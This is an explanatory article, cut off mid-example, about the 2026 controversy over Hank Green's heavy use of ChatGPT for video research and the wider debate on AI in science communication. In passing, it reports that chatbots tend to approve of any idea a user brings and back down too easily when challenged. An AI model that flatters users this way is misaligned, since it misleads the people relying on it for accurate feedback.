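# The Hank Green AI controversy and the place of AI in science communication

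## What happened between Hank Green and his audience

The Hank Green AI controversy was a dispute between Hank Green, an American science communicator, and his audience. It began at the end of July 2026, when viewers heard Green say "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase they knew from chatbots, and suspected that AI had written his script. Green denied this but admitted that he had come to rely too heavily on ChatGPT when researching his videos. Within ten days he had apologised, paused several projects and published rules for his own use of AI.

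### Green, Complexly and the nerdfighters

Green has been making videos for almost twenty years. On 1 January 2007, he and his brother John, a novelist, began a project called Brotherhood 2.0. According to the encyclopedia article *Hank Green*, the brothers gave up all written communication with each other for a year and instead talked through videos posted every weekday on a public YouTube channel, Vlogbrothers. They continued making videos after the year ended. Their fans are called nerdfighters. Nearly 100 people came to the first gathering the brothers arranged for them, in 2008, despite only three days' notice.

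The audience has grown considerably since. UTS (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary on the ethics of YouTubers, reports more than 4 million subscribers for Vlogbrothers and more than 3 million for Green's personal channel, hankschannel. SciShow, an educational channel that answers science questions, has almost 8.5 million, and Crash Course, which teaches school and college subjects, has over 17 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m mortified’*, put Green's total at about 32 million. That is roughly the sum of the four channels' subscribers, so a fan who subscribes to all four is counted four times.

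SciShow and Crash Course belong to Complexly, a production company that the brothers founded and used to own outright. They turned it into a nonprofit in early 2026. TheTVDB, a programme database, dates their announcement, "We Just Sold Our Company for $0", to 4 February. Green told YouTube's company blog that they had thought about the change for years because it was a "one-way door". He said he could withdraw an app that failed but could not turn a nonprofit back into a business. He put the staff at 88 people, having said "over 70" in *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos*, an interview that February with The Verge's podcast Decoder. Complexly also makes "Ask Hank Anything", the series in which the controversy started.

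The interview on YouTube's blog partly explains why fans took the matter so personally. When the film of John's novel *The Fault in Our Stars* brought Vlogbrothers a rush of new viewers, the brothers chose to keep making videos for their existing audience rather than adapt the channel to the newcomers. Green said that Vlogbrothers was trying "to create a cohesive community", and that a channel does not build one by chasing the largest possible audience each time.

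Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy*, the fullest chronology of the affair, describes Green as a sharp public critic of AI on environmental, economic and social grounds who stopped short of calling it useless. Complexly already had an AI policy, a published statement of what it would and would not use AI for. Some time before the controversy, Green told Digiday that any words from ChatGPT in a script would be "a failure of the policy", so viewers who thought they had caught him reading a chatbot's words were holding him to his own standard.

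### How a chatbot fits into the making of a video

ChatGPT and other chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write text. Developers first train it to predict how a piece of text continues, using an algorithm that adjusts the model after each round of attempts to improve its predictions. They then use sample answers and ratings to train it to answer questions the way people prefer. The trained model can write an answer on almost any subject, one fragment of a word at a time, and the answer is about equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. The second stage of training also leaves the model with certain habits of phrase, such as thanking a user who objects. Current chatbots can also search the web before they answer, so a science communicator can ask for papers on a subject and get a list with summaries in a few minutes.

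Making a science video takes roughly eight stages, and the disagreement about Green's case is mostly over which stages should involve AI. On 22 July, Green published a video about the example in the first row.

| Stage | What the communicator does | What AI can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Decides what the video will argue, for instance that the stars we can see with our own eyes are unusual ones | Suggest subjects and angles |
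| Finding papers | Looks for primary sources: the papers, datasets or documents that first reported a finding | Search, and return a list |
| Summarising | Reads the papers and works out what they found | Condense one paper, or fifty, into a few paragraphs |
| Notes | Writes down the facts, figures and explanations to work from | Write the notes |
| Outline | Puts the points in order | Propose an order |
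| Script | Writes the words to say on camera | Draft or edit them |
| Images | Makes or finds pictures and charts | Generate them from a description |
| Checking | Compares the script and images with the primary sources | Flag possible mistakes |

In practice the stages overlap, and a conversation with a guest may have no full script. "Research aid", the term Green used, covers the early stages in the table, where AI helps before writing begins by finding papers, summarising them or introducing someone to a subject. LLM-generated notes on a subject are harder to classify. Someone who speaks from them has not had AI write a script, but some of the model's wording, and its choice of what to mention first, can still end up in the video.

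### A wrong graphic, then four words

The first incident was small. In "You Have Never Seen a Normal Star", a 22 July video on his personal channel, Green showed a graphic of how a sphere's volume increases with its radius. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a star with 100 times the Sun's radius has a million times its volume. The graphic got the mathematics wrong, and Plagiarism Today judged from its look that AI had made it. Green apologised, said that he had been in a rush and had found the image online, and cut that part of the video. If that is what happened, he had not generated the graphic himself, but had used it without checking the mathematics, which would have taken one line of arithmetic.

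A week later, on 29 July, an episode of "Ask Hank Anything" came out with the creator SoupyTime as guest. Part of it was about human language. At one point the video cuts to "future Hank", a comment Green added later. Pearl (2026), in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use*, quotes in full the sentence that caught viewers' attention. It begins "A better way to say it, and I appreciate the pushback, is" and then defines a word as something humans invented, made by bodies and brains together.

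Pearl remarks that chatbots constantly use that phrase when a user has corrected them. In the cutaway it seemed to come from nowhere, and many viewers concluded that someone had asked ChatGPT for the passage, objected to the first version, and copied the second into the script along with the chatbot's opening courtesy, which Green then read aloud. Plagiarism Today recalls that a Canadian lawmaker had done much the same thing only days before, which made the explanation more plausible. The clip went viral.

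Accounts differ on who posted the episode and on its date. *Hank Green's problem is not with AI* (UTS and Lindsay, 2026) places it on Complexly's channel, while Plagiarism Today writes as if Green had posted it himself. It was almost certainly on Complexly's channel, since the series belongs to the company and earlier episodes are there. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) dates the episode to August, which can hardly be right, because Pearl was already reporting on the backlash on 1 August and Green had explained himself twice by then.

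### Green's two statements

Green first explained himself in a post on X. According to *If Even Hank Green Uses AI, What Hope Is There* (Donaldson, 2026), he was answering someone who had asked whether he was reading out text from an LLM. He said he was not, and that the phrase was an ad-lib he had meant for SoupyTime. But he conceded that the video had an "AI feel" and explained, in a line Lindsay quotes, "I was relying too much on generated notes." He called this "a bad habit" at a time when he had taken on too much, and said he had been "under a ton of pressure" to produce the video. People reacted badly to the post, and he deleted it.

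Green posted the second statement, which was much longer, in the nerdfighters' forum on Reddit, as a reply in a discussion of the post he had deleted. He wrote that he was "mortified" to have let so many people down and that he had been "relying too heavily on AI as a research aid". He acknowledged that AI had quickly turned up a lot of papers he had not known about. But he had lost the chance "to find all of my own ways into and around a topic", and he thought his work was worse for it.

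In the statement, Green also wrote that the "level of dopamine" he got from LLMs, and from "doing more and more and more", was not healthy, and that neither his wife Katherine nor his brother thought he had been living healthily. Some of the press treated this as a confession of addiction. Donaldson uses the word, and Lindsay cites a headline in which Green confesses to "AI Addiction". Lindsay points out that he never said that, and she takes the passage to be mainly about overwork.

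He also wrote that he was "not a pure AI-hater", a position that would not satisfy fans who wanted nothing to do with AI. He was deeply disturbed by how companies had trained the models, thought everyone should be alarmed at how fast those companies were trying to concentrate economic power, and worried about the climate. He did not conclude from this that the technology should not exist. He expected readers to disagree with him about how to use AI, or whether to use it at all, and conceded that they were "more likely to be right than I am". His greatest fear was of "ruining myself for people". He sounds quite different in the interview on YouTube's blog, where he says of Vlogbrothers "We can mess up" and professes not to care if people think less of the brothers for it.

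Pearl found many replies that supported Green and a few outright denunciations. One called the affair "disgusting" and predicted that it would set science communication back by years. Most of the critics were more torn. One left open whether AI had valid uses but wrote that the community the brothers had built over twenty years was never going to accept it. Another supposed that Green had forgotten to be awesome, a joke on the nerdfighters' motto, "Don't forget to be awesome".

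The controversy also led people to question an older SciShow video. Many knitters had found the channel's 2025 video about knitting condescending, and both Green and SciShow had apologised. According to Plagiarism Today, most people blamed human error at the time. Now several asked whether AI had written that script as well. Green said it had not and pointed to Complexly's policy. He could probably have done little else, since viewers have no way to check how a year-old script was written.

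### Pauses, rules and the press

Green announced that he would make less, but reports differed on what he would cut. Rogelberg reported on 4 August that Green planned to pause hankschannel and his two daily online word puzzles, Smush and 4×3. Pearl understood him to mean that the puzzles would stop but the channel would only slow down. Either way, these were Green's personal projects, not Complexly's shows. Cobb (2026), in *Creators and Platforms Are Grappling With AI Usage in Real Time*, wrote that he would be pulling back from creating for a while, which is roughly right but too broad, because he appeared in a new Vlogbrothers video two days after her column.

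In that video, released on Friday 7 August, Green presented his personal AI policy. Its five rules bar him, among other things, from using an LLM as a source or to write, edit or outline any part of a script. The following Monday, Plagiarism Today wrote that the video had brought the affair to "something of an ending", with fans still divided between worry, disappointment, confusion and support.

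By then the coverage had moved on from Green to what other people in his position should do. On 8 August, Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* asked several science communicators and academics where AI belongs in their work. The communicators were much warier of letting AI write for the public than of using it behind the scenes, as Green had admitted doing. On the same day, Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) discussed his case alongside that of Jerry Falade, an author whose $2 million book deal had just collapsed amid rumours that he had used AI, which he denied. Axios argued that suspicion alone could now wreck a career, and that neither denial nor disclosure (telling the audience that one has used AI, and for what) was sure to help. Green's case only partly fits that argument. He lost some goodwill, but he chose the pauses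 himself, and Donaldson, who was scathing about him, did not expect him to lose any business. Cobb reported on 25 August that creators and the companies that work with them were reconsidering their own use of AI.

### What he admitted and what he denied

Green admitted to using ChatGPT heavily for research and to working from AI-generated notes. He denied that an LLM had written the line about pushback or that he had read out an AI-written script. Reports have not always separated what he admitted from what he denied. On 27 August, UTS stated as fact that he had left AI phrasing in a script and read it out by accident, which viewers had suspected, but it gave no new evidence. It also said he had admitted to relying on AI for script writing, which contradicts every other account of what he said.

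Scientific American makes the opposite mistake. It states flatly that a chatbot did not write the line, though its only evidence is Green's word. His explanation is plausible, since he had just been talking to a guest and people do thank each other for objections. But none of these accounts cites the notes, a draft or a record of his exchanges with ChatGPT, any of which might settle the matter. Plagiarism Today leaves the origin of the line open, which seems right.

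Sources differ on what Green said in his denial. According to Cobb, he said that he had not been reading from a script. According to Plagiarism Today, he said that the line was not in the script, and Rogelberg also writes that he used ChatGPT to research "the video's script". The difference somewhat affects how much to make of the "AI feel" that Green conceded. If he was speaking freely from AI-generated notes, he could have repeated a chatbot's phrases without reading out any full sentence it wrote. Writing a script first would have given him another chance to put the material in his own words.

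His two statements also describe somewhat different practices. On X, in a post he deleted, he spoke of AI-generated notes. On Reddit he wrote that he had been using AI to locate papers and other resources, and that viewers were still getting "my takes based on what I read, know, and learn". The X statement is the larger admission, because someone who works from a chatbot's notes may have left at least part of the reading to it, while someone who uses it to find papers still has to read them.

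Green was definite about the four words but less sure about his work as a whole. He wrote that viewers needed to know that his words were his own. He did not think this had stopped being true, but he had been moving so fast that "my own process isn't actually clear to me". He wanted to be able to guarantee it in future.

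## The view that AI should stay out of the work

Some of Green's critics would have allowed AI at one stage of his work and not at another, but others wanted none of it. In *Hank Green, Science, History, and Misinformation*, the blogger aeta argued that LLMs had no place anywhere in Green's process. aeta made an exception for working scientists, who might want a model to search hundreds of papers for a link nobody has noticed, but argued that a generalist covering breathing machines or knitting can't vet what the model returns. aeta, who also explains research for a living, didn't claim to be an exception. The post is still fairly kind to Green, and aeta was glad that he had listened to his wife and brother and was taking a break.

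The fan comments that Pearl quoted were just as mixed, but he took them from a single Reddit discussion and did not count them, so they show what people objected to but not how many of Green's viewers agreed. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* (2026) reports a Gartner survey in which half of US consumers preferred brands that keep generative AI out of their advertising and other public material. Among millennials and Gen Z, 57% thought generative AI had made content worse. These findings show real hostility, but Green used ChatGPT behind the scenes, and preferences about advertising are weak evidence of how people view that kind of use.

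### People watch Green for his own thinking

Facts about stars are easy to find, so someone who watches hankschannel presumably wants to know what Hank Green noticed about them. If a chatbot picks the papers, it has made some of those choices for him. Plagiarism Today, whose writer is a long-time fan, argues that the Green brothers made their name by being open and human, so everything they publish is supposed to represent them as people. Fans feared that "the connection wasn't real". Hank Green partly conceded the point when he said he had lost his own ways into a subject.

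The author Chuck Wendig (2026) applies this idea well beyond science videos. In *25 Reasons Why You Posting AI Makes Me Wanna Punch You*, he complains about a celebrity who had ChatGPT write lists of emotional support for her children. The lists may have been good, but he objects that she handed over something that mattered because it came from her.

In June 2025 YouTube gave premium subscribers in the US a feature that used AI to pick excerpts from videos and string them together to answer a search. The company later dropped it. "People just didn't like it," a YouTube vice president said in remarks quoted by Rogelberg, adding that viewers wanted to hear from creators. This is a little evidence for keeping AI out of the work, but the feature chopped up finished videos, and people could dislike that without minding how a creator had found the papers.

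One reply is that Green has never worked alone. Complexly has dozens of staff, and he has said that he no longer runs SciShow from day to day, so its viewers have long heard him present other people's research. aeta anticipated this reply. Busy people have always leaned on underlings and then blamed them, aeta argues, and ChatGPT is the perfect underling. aeta, who is a human underling, adds that an LLM "will never know" when it is passing on a popular misconception. "Never" is too strong, since chatbots correct plenty of well-known myths. Still, a good human researcher can tell the presenter that the whole premise is wrong, and is accountable for the work in a way that a chatbot is not.

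So the argument is strongest where Green speaks for himself, on Vlogbrothers and hankschannel, and fairly weak on SciShow. Viewers probably see "Ask Hank Anything" as his too, since his name is in the title.

Lindsay quotes one critic, Alex Shultz, who wrote that if Green really had ad-libbed the line about pushback, as he said, then he was "emulating the cadence of a chatbot, which is probably worse" than lying. That is hard to agree with, because everyone picks up phrases from what they read all day, while a lie to the audience would have been a deliberate wrong. Shultz has a point about influence, though, since someone who has absorbed a chatbot's phrasing may also have absorbed some of its framing without noticing.

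### What Green and Complexly had promised

Green's use of ChatGPT also looked inconsistent with a furious video he posted in 2025 about Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. He had scrolled through a feed of its output, which included Martin Luther King Jr. talking in Gen Z slang, and he captioned his video "Give me a single reason why Sora2 should exist." According to The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty*, he called the product a "lawsuit magnet", said that people who scrolled such feeds for fun should rethink how they used media, and argued that "friction matters", meaning that deepfakes should be harder to make. Viewers were grateful; one felt "vindication" that Green was as upset about AI as they were, and another said that nobody else in their life was reacting adequately.

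Those viewers had some reason to feel let down, but the video does not show that he was a hypocrite. He was attacking fake footage of real people and a company that seemed to be drifting towards advertising, and someone can object to both and still ask a chatbot for papers about red dwarfs. The remark about friction applies more directly to his own use of AI, because ChatGPT had taken the friction out of his research and, by his own account, the research suffered.

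Donaldson mentions that many fans already saw Green as a fence-sitter on AI and data centres. In late 2025 a video titled *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* attacked an episode that Green had hosted and the group Control AI had sponsored, arguing that talk of human extinction distracted people from present harms such as disinformation. Fans who thought Green shared their complete rejection of AI were partly attributing their own views to him.

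Green's use of AI is harder to reconcile with Complexly's own promise. In an undated note accompanying Crash Course's *How Should AI Be Governed?*, Complexly told viewers that it used no AI to make the series and that every Complexly video is "lovingly, painstakingly human-made". The "Ask Hank Anything" episode was a Complexly video, and Green admitted relying on AI-generated notes. Most viewers would have taken the promise to rule out such notes, even if a video made from them could technically be called human-made, so I think the charge of inconsistency is justified here.

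### Training data and the power of AI companies

Many people object to LLMs no matter how good the output is. AI companies used much of their training text without asking or paying the people who wrote it. Donaldson calls the technology "the plagiarism machine". Someone who shares her view can object to Green's videos without finding a mistake in them, and a more accurate chatbot would not change their mind.

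Some people complain that critics of AI apply what Axios, describing the mood in entertainment, calls a "purity test", treating a chatbot that guides someone's thinking just like one that generates the whole work. Treating them alike makes sense if the critic objects to how the model was trained, since the same company trained the same model on the same books, whichever stage of the work it helps with. It would be confused if the critic's concern were plagiarism in the script.

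A user can reply that no author would be paid if Green gave up ChatGPT. He also used it to find papers, which at least leads back to the people who wrote them. Critics can answer that using a product rewards the company that made it, which is true, though one customer adds only slightly to that reward. The objection would not apply to a model whose makers had obtained permission for all their training text, so it is an objection to how companies built the present chatbots, not to AI research aids as such.

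Green shares the worry about AI companies' power. In the Sora video he mocked OpenAI for turning to advertising when its business plan had been to replace 40% of workers at a fraction of the cost. A creator who comes to depend on ChatGPT gives OpenAI a little more of the power he warns about. Green's example could matter more than his own use, because millions of people listen to him. But he used ChatGPT privately, so he wasn't really promoting it, at least until he had to admit using it.

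### One conversation and a whole data centre

The strength of the environmental objection depends heavily on which estimate is used. Chatbots run in data centres, which use electricity and, in many cases, fresh water for cooling. An undated leaflet from the Indiana Geological and Water Survey puts a single ChatGPT conversation at 140 watt-hours, enough to run a 1,000-watt microwave for about eight minutes, and 16.9 fluid ounces of water, or one small bottle. These figures are high, and people dispute them.

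Even so, they are small compared with everything else a person uses. In *The AI water issue is fake*, Andy Masley, a writer who defends data centres against their environmental critics, puts the average American's water footprint at 422 gallons a day. Willison repeats the figure in a post with the same title. By the leaflet's own estimate, 422 gallons would cover about 3,200 conversations. If Green had held a hundred a day, he would have added about 3% to an average footprint. Masley concludes that someone who uses AI contributes almost nothing to water problems compared with the rest of their day, and for an individual the arithmetic supports him.

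Although each query uses little water, the leaflet puts ChatGPT's total use at 39 million gallons a day worldwide, or roughly 300 million of those bottles. Each data centre also draws its water from a particular place, so the small amount per query doesn't help a town whose reservoir is dry. On a Brookings podcast (2026), the researcher Joe Kane said that a typical data centre uses about 300,000 gallons a day, as much as a thousand households, while a large one can use 5 million, as much as a town of up to 50,000 people.

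Comparisons can make a data centre's water use look too large or too small. Kane's comparison with a town assumes about 100 gallons per resident. At Masley's figure of 422 gallons per person, the same 5 million gallons matches the use of only about 12,000 people. Masley also calculates that all US data centres consumed about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023, and most of them were serving the ordinary internet, including YouTube. That figure predates much of the present building boom. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a podcast from less than two weeks before Green's video, Masley was still arguing that data centres are not especially resource-intensive, while communities across the US were seeking to halt their construction.

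Green had covered all this himself in a December 2025 video. *Notes on Hank Green's Video on AI Water Usage* (Smith, 2025) records the comparison of 260 billion gallons a year for AI worldwide with 20 trillion for American corn, about 40% of which is made into fuel. AI therefore uses little more than 1% as much water as the corn. But another viewer, Walker, noted that many data centres use treated municipal water, while much of farming does not. Walker also complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, counted only running the models and left out training them, making chips and construction. A user on the forum thread *Why is Everyone So Wrong About AI Water Use?* (2025) also took from the video that AI companies do not publish their usage and that the strain depends on the location.

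Green was talking about the whole AI rollout when he later pleaded, "please don't make our biggest problem worse", which is consistent with thinking his own queries harmless. Critics can fairly respond that the rollout is made up of individual queries, but that is a much better reason for collective restraint, or for rules about where companies may build, than for anger at Green for looking up papers.

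### The knitting video comes back

Once viewers know that someone has used AI, they start to wonder whether it was behind the older work too. Donaldson asked how many people would now rewatch two years of Green's videos and suspect that a chatbot caused every mistake. Viewers did roughly that with SciShow's knitting video.

The video, "Physicists Don't Understand Why Knitting Works", came out in September 2025. The Daily Dot's *A tremendous disservice* (2025) reported knitters' complaints that it reduced their craft to simple loops and ignored centuries of mathematical problem-solving. White (2025), in *SciShow Pulls Segment about Knitting After Complaints*, adds that it got terminology and illustrations wrong. Green responded on TikTok, calling knitting a "tremendous, bonkers technology". He said he had been slow to respond because he did not want to "bulldoze" a team he no longer ran. The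 Daily Dot's *I hope this makes sense* reported that viewers were asking where the apology was.

SciShow then took the video down. In a statement quoted in The Daily Dot's *We are really sorry*, SciShow said its worst failing was language that fitted a long history of belittling textile work, much of it done by women. It also admitted to leaving out historical context. Knitters liked this apology better. A commenter from a research group whose paper SciShow had cited defended some of the science, explaining that nobody can yet accurately model how much a plain knitted fabric will curl.

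When viewers raised the matter again in August 2026, Green denied that AI had written the script. aeta did not quite accuse SciShow of using AI, but wrote that the errors covered every way in which using LLMs can go wrong. However, aeta's own example is someone with no expertise and no time who picks a badly labelled stock photo, which people did long before ChatGPT. The mistakes fit a hurried human writer just as well. Green's habit in 2026 is also weak evidence of how a team he did not run wrote a script the year before. I see no good reason to doubt his denial.

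The suspicion does harm even if it is wrong. Plagiarism Today observes that people forgive human errors far more readily than AI errors, so Green's admission made an old mistake harder to forgive. Some critics also would not take a limited admission at face value. aeta, for example, believes that creators who admit to one very specific use are lying and probably have more controversial ones to hide. By that reasoning, a confession is evidence of further guilt, and nothing Green said could have satisfied such critics. If he had avoided AI, he would have had nothing to confess. That is a practical reason to abstain, but it isn't evidence about whether the older videos were any good.

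### Asking another scientist

Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist who makes videos as "Raven the Science Maven", prefers to ask other scientists rather than AI when a subject lies outside her expertise. She told Scientific American that she hoped communicators could "rebel against it and get back to building community". She does use AI for coding and to understand what her audience is interested in, but both uses are separate from learning the science.

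A colleague can tell a writer what a list of papers can't, for example that a famous result has never convinced anyone in the field. But colleagues have limited time. A biologist with a doctorate and a large following can get an astronomer to answer an email, while a newcomer may wait for weeks, and even Baxter's friends would tire of a question for every video. The choice of expert also matters. SciShow had drawn on research into the physics of knitting and still offended knitters. One, who had knitted by hand for over 20 years and programmed industrial knitting machines for six, pointed out that many terms differ between the two trades. Calling a hand knitter would probably have saved the video by catching problems that a second physicist might have missed.

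### Whether anyone can still avoid AI

A communicator who avoids chatbots will still often see AI summaries when searching the web. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found AI summaries on 18% of Google searches. By July 2026, two analytics firms put the share at 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Careful searchers probably see summaries even more often, because in Pew's data they appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words but 53% of those with ten or more.

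The problem is worse with pictures. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reported that AI images had reached that share by May 2025 on Adobe Stock, a library where creators buy illustrations. Customers can filter them out, but one complained in *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a discussion on Adobe's forum, that most of the illustrations were still AI-generated with the filter on. In another discussion, *Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use*, a video editor said that at least three of ten downloads were AI-generated and had nearly gone into finished work. Two complaints aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but they show how a careful person could end up in the same situation as Green did with his graphic of the spheres.

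People who try hardest to avoid AI therefore qualify their promises. The YouTuber Veronica Explains keeps LLMs out of her scripts and promises in *So-called "AI" disclosure* not to use AI-generated images "knowingly", adding in a footnote that she can't be certain. She also discloses that search engines show her AI summaries, and that software drafts her captions, removes backgrounds and steadies shaky footage. The University of Michigan's Science, Technology, and Public Policy programme refuses to use generative AI for its publications, for reasons that include accuracy, copyright and cost. But STPP (2025) promises to avoid publishing other people's AI-generated work only "to the best of our ability". UTS quotes Green as making a similar promise in his new policy, to use "best efforts" to remove any AI image or music that gets into a video by accident.

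Abstaining can still be worthwhile. A communicator can choose not to speak from notes written by ChatGPT, and can scroll past a search summary to the paper itself. A promise to avoid AI is workable if it covers only the communicator's own choices. Guaranteeing that nothing in the finished video came from AI would require checking the origin of every picture, which would be impossible to establish for some of them.

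## The view that AI is a fair research aid

People who consider AI a fair research aid distinguish learning a subject from explaining it. In their view, a communicator can use a chatbot to prepare for a video as long as the explanation is the communicator's own and the chatbot writes none of it. Green appealed to this distinction when he told fans that they were still getting his takes.

*What Do I Lose If I Give This to AI?*, a Future Tools essay by a YouTuber who covers AI, sets out one version of this view. The writer asks chatbots for the strongest arguments on both sides of a question but won't let them supply opinions or write scripts. The writer also recalls an app that Green built with the chatbot Claude, which let people click on any point in the Artemis mission's timeline and see photos taken around then. Green made a video about building it, and the writer remembers "basically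 zero backlash". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that many viewers objected to something narrower than any use of AI.

### More papers than anyone can read

Kanta Dihal, an associate professor of science communication at Imperial College London, told Scientific American that "at a human pace, it's almost impossible to keep up with science". She would welcome a system that could do the filtering for communicators, who are also under pressure to produce quickly.

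The arithmetic supports her. Journals publish roughly three million papers a year. Someone who read ten every working day, far more than most scientists manage, would finish about 2,500 a year, or one in 1,200. The total may well grow faster because scientists are adopting AI too. *AI is Changing Science* (Cutts, 2026) says researchers use it for everything from data analysis to planning and carrying out entire studies.

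Someone making a video about stars might need to read only a few dozen papers, not three million, but it is hard to know which ones. Communicators therefore need some sort of filter, but the number of papers doesn't establish that it should be a chatbot. Journal editors, review articles, databases and university press offices were filtering research long before ChatGPT.

A chatbot accepts questions in ordinary language, which gives it one real advantage over a database for a generalist. Someone who doesn't know what specialists call a problem can describe it and still find the specialists' papers on it, if the papers exist and the chatbot reports them correctly. Joe Hanson, who hosts the PBS series *Be Smart*, told Scientific American that he had used AI to "wade through the complexity" of the topics he covers. He added that gains in efficiency must not reduce the audience's trust, which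 he called "our currency".

Green said ChatGPT had found papers he hadn't known about. His remark is fairly good evidence that AI can help with research, because he made it while apologizing, when he had good reason to play down the benefit.

Matthew Zeitlin, a journalist at Heatmap, went further, saying that Green "was actually experiencing AI-assisted productivity increases". Axios quoted him and noted that AI leaders promise such increases. Zeitlin was probably right about the quantity of work, though nobody seems to have measured it. But making more videos in the same time is a gain only if they stay about as good, and Green thought his had become worse. He may have been too hard on himself, as people often are when they apologise.

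### How common the habit is

Many people in jobs similar to Green's use AI for research, although surveys of journalists are easier to find than surveys of YouTubers. The survey closest to his profession is of members of Science Writers and Communicators of Canada. *SWCC Approves Generative AI Ethical Guidelines* (Science Writers and Communicators of Canada, 2025) reported that just over half of those who answered used generative AI, while 38% did not and had no plans to start. *Navigating Generative AI* (Lavender, 2026) describes the survey as online, with a non-random sample. The association has a little over 200 members, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply.

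The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* has the best sample of journalists, one broadly representative of the profession in Britain. Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* gives Australian figures. Reynolds (2026) gives newer, global figures from a survey by Cision, a company that sells public relations software. The publisher Elsevier surveyed scientists, and Cursor, a Dutch university's news site, covered the results in *Elsevier reports*.

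| Source | Who answered | How many use AI | Use for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Writers and Communicators of Canada | Members of the association, 2025 | 16% frequently, 36% occasionally | Summarising complex topics is among the popular uses |
| Reuters Institute | 1,004 UK journalists, August to November 2024 | 56% at least weekly | 22% use it for story research at least monthly |
| Medianet | 803 Australian journalists | 54%, up from 37% in 2024 | Summarising documents and research are among the main uses |
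| Reynolds | Journalists worldwide, 2026 | 79% | 43% |
| Cursor | 3,200 researchers worldwide | 58%, up from 34% a year earlier | 61% use it to find recent research |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the Reuters Institute counted any use of AI, including simple rule-based automation. The most common use was transcribing or captioning recordings. Only 4% of the journalists it surveyed used AI for story research every day, so relying on AI as Green did would have been unusual among them in 2024.

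It has probably become less unusual since. According to The Open Notebook's *Key Questions for Journalists to Consider Before Using Generative AI* (2025), 45% of the 3,016 journalists Cision surveyed in May 2024 had begun using generative AI at least "a little". Cision's later surveys imply 67% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. Cision may have changed its question or surveyed different people, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

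Elsevier's 61% figure for using AI to find papers must cover only the researchers who use AI, because just 58% of the whole sample do. That is about 35% of everyone surveyed. So a communicator who follows Raven Baxter's advice to ask a scientist instead of a chatbot has a fair chance of reaching someone who uses a chatbot to find papers.

Journalists seem to use AI more for research than for writing. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 22% used it at least monthly for story research and 10% for first drafts. In Cision's survey, 43% used it for research, which Press Gazette describes as "research and fact-checking", and 27% used it to create content, which is still a large share for a practice that is supposed to be off limits.

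Not all science journalists rule out AI for writing. In *Role and perceptions of AI in science journalists' work*, Weitkamp, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) surveyed journalists in Brazil, India and the UK and found that many used AI for simple tasks such as transcription and help with writing. Worries about accuracy held them back from more sophisticated uses such as data analysis. Brazilians especially used it to write in a second language. For a Brazilian reporter with good sources and imperfect English, help with wording may be the most defensible use of AI, and research a riskier one. A rule that allows AI for research but forbids it for writing suits someone like Green, who has been making videos in his first language for almost twenty years.

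The Reuters Institute also found that story research ranked fourth among the tasks for which journalists used AI themselves, but eighth among those for which they saw their news outlet using it. The report suggests that some may be uncomfortable telling colleagues. If so, journalists do a good deal of research with AI without their newsrooms or audiences knowing.

The averages obscure how little members agreed, as the Canadian members' comments quoted by Lavender show. One feared losing a competitive edge, saying "if I don't use it I won't be able to accomplish as much". Another told colleagues who used AI that doing so helped "to compete yourself out of a job".

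### Search engines and human assistants

Scientific American describes AI as entering science communication "as a research assistant", and people also compare chatbots to search engines. Few people think less of a science communicator for using Google or employing a researcher. If a chatbot does the same job, it is hard to see why Green should have apologised.

Using a chatbot to find papers is much like using a search engine, which also ranks results by a method that outsiders cannot fully inspect. But search engine users choose more for themselves: they pick the search terms, scan a page of titles and open some of them. A chatbot typically provides a handful of papers and a reason for each.

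The larger difference comes after the paper is found. A traditional search engine returns links, so somebody still has to open the paper to learn its findings. A chatbot can also explain them. If the communicator relies on that explanation alone, nobody involved in the video has read the paper. The comparison with a search engine therefore fits the use Green described on Reddit, but not the generated notes he mentioned on X.

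A competent human assistant who writes notes has read the papers, so the second comparison looks better here. The communicator can also ask the assistant why a famous study is missing from the notes, and may learn that its results failed to replicate or that the library had no copy. A chatbot will answer the same question immediately and at any hour, which few assistants will. But its answer is newly generated text and may not describe why it left the study out. It may also back down too easily when challenged. Future Tools complains that chatbots tend to approve of any idea a user brings, and the writer prefers to test ideas by phone with a friend.

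The essay raises another difference that neither comparison captures. A person who learns about a subject from a book, a video and a conversation gets several views and has to reconcile them. A chatbot reconciles the views itself and gives one answer, often somewhere near the middle. The same few chatbots also serve many communicators. Ten human assistants would probably find rather different papers, but ten people who ask ChatGPT similar questions may well get similar papers, and their videos could end up with the same emphasis.

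Green would have to answer to viewers for an error whether it came from an employee, a website or ChatGPT, just as he had to answer for the graphic of the spheres. But an employee is accountable too, so two people have a reason to get things right, while with a chatbot only Green does. A chatbot can still be a fair aid, but a communicator who replaces an assistant with one has to do more checking than before, and Green was doing less.

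Cutts advises reporters that knowing their beat well will help them see through hype about AI in science. The same knowledge makes a chatbot's summary easier to check. An astronomer, for example, can quickly spot a strange claim about red dwarfs. Green covers stars one week and language the next, so a chatbot helps him most on the subjects where he is least able to notice its mistakes.

### From a paper to a spoken sentence

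All of this assumes that research ends somewhere and writing begins. Generated notes make that hard to maintain, as an invented example shows.

Suppose astronomers count every star they can detect within 30 light years of the Sun. They report in a paper that 72% are red dwarfs, which are small, cool and dim, and that they have probably missed some of the faintest. A communicator asks a chatbot what a typical star is like, and the chatbot replies, "About three quarters of all stars are red dwarfs. The bright stars in our night sky are the exceptions." The communicator then says on camera, "Three out of four stars are dim little red things, and you have never seen one."

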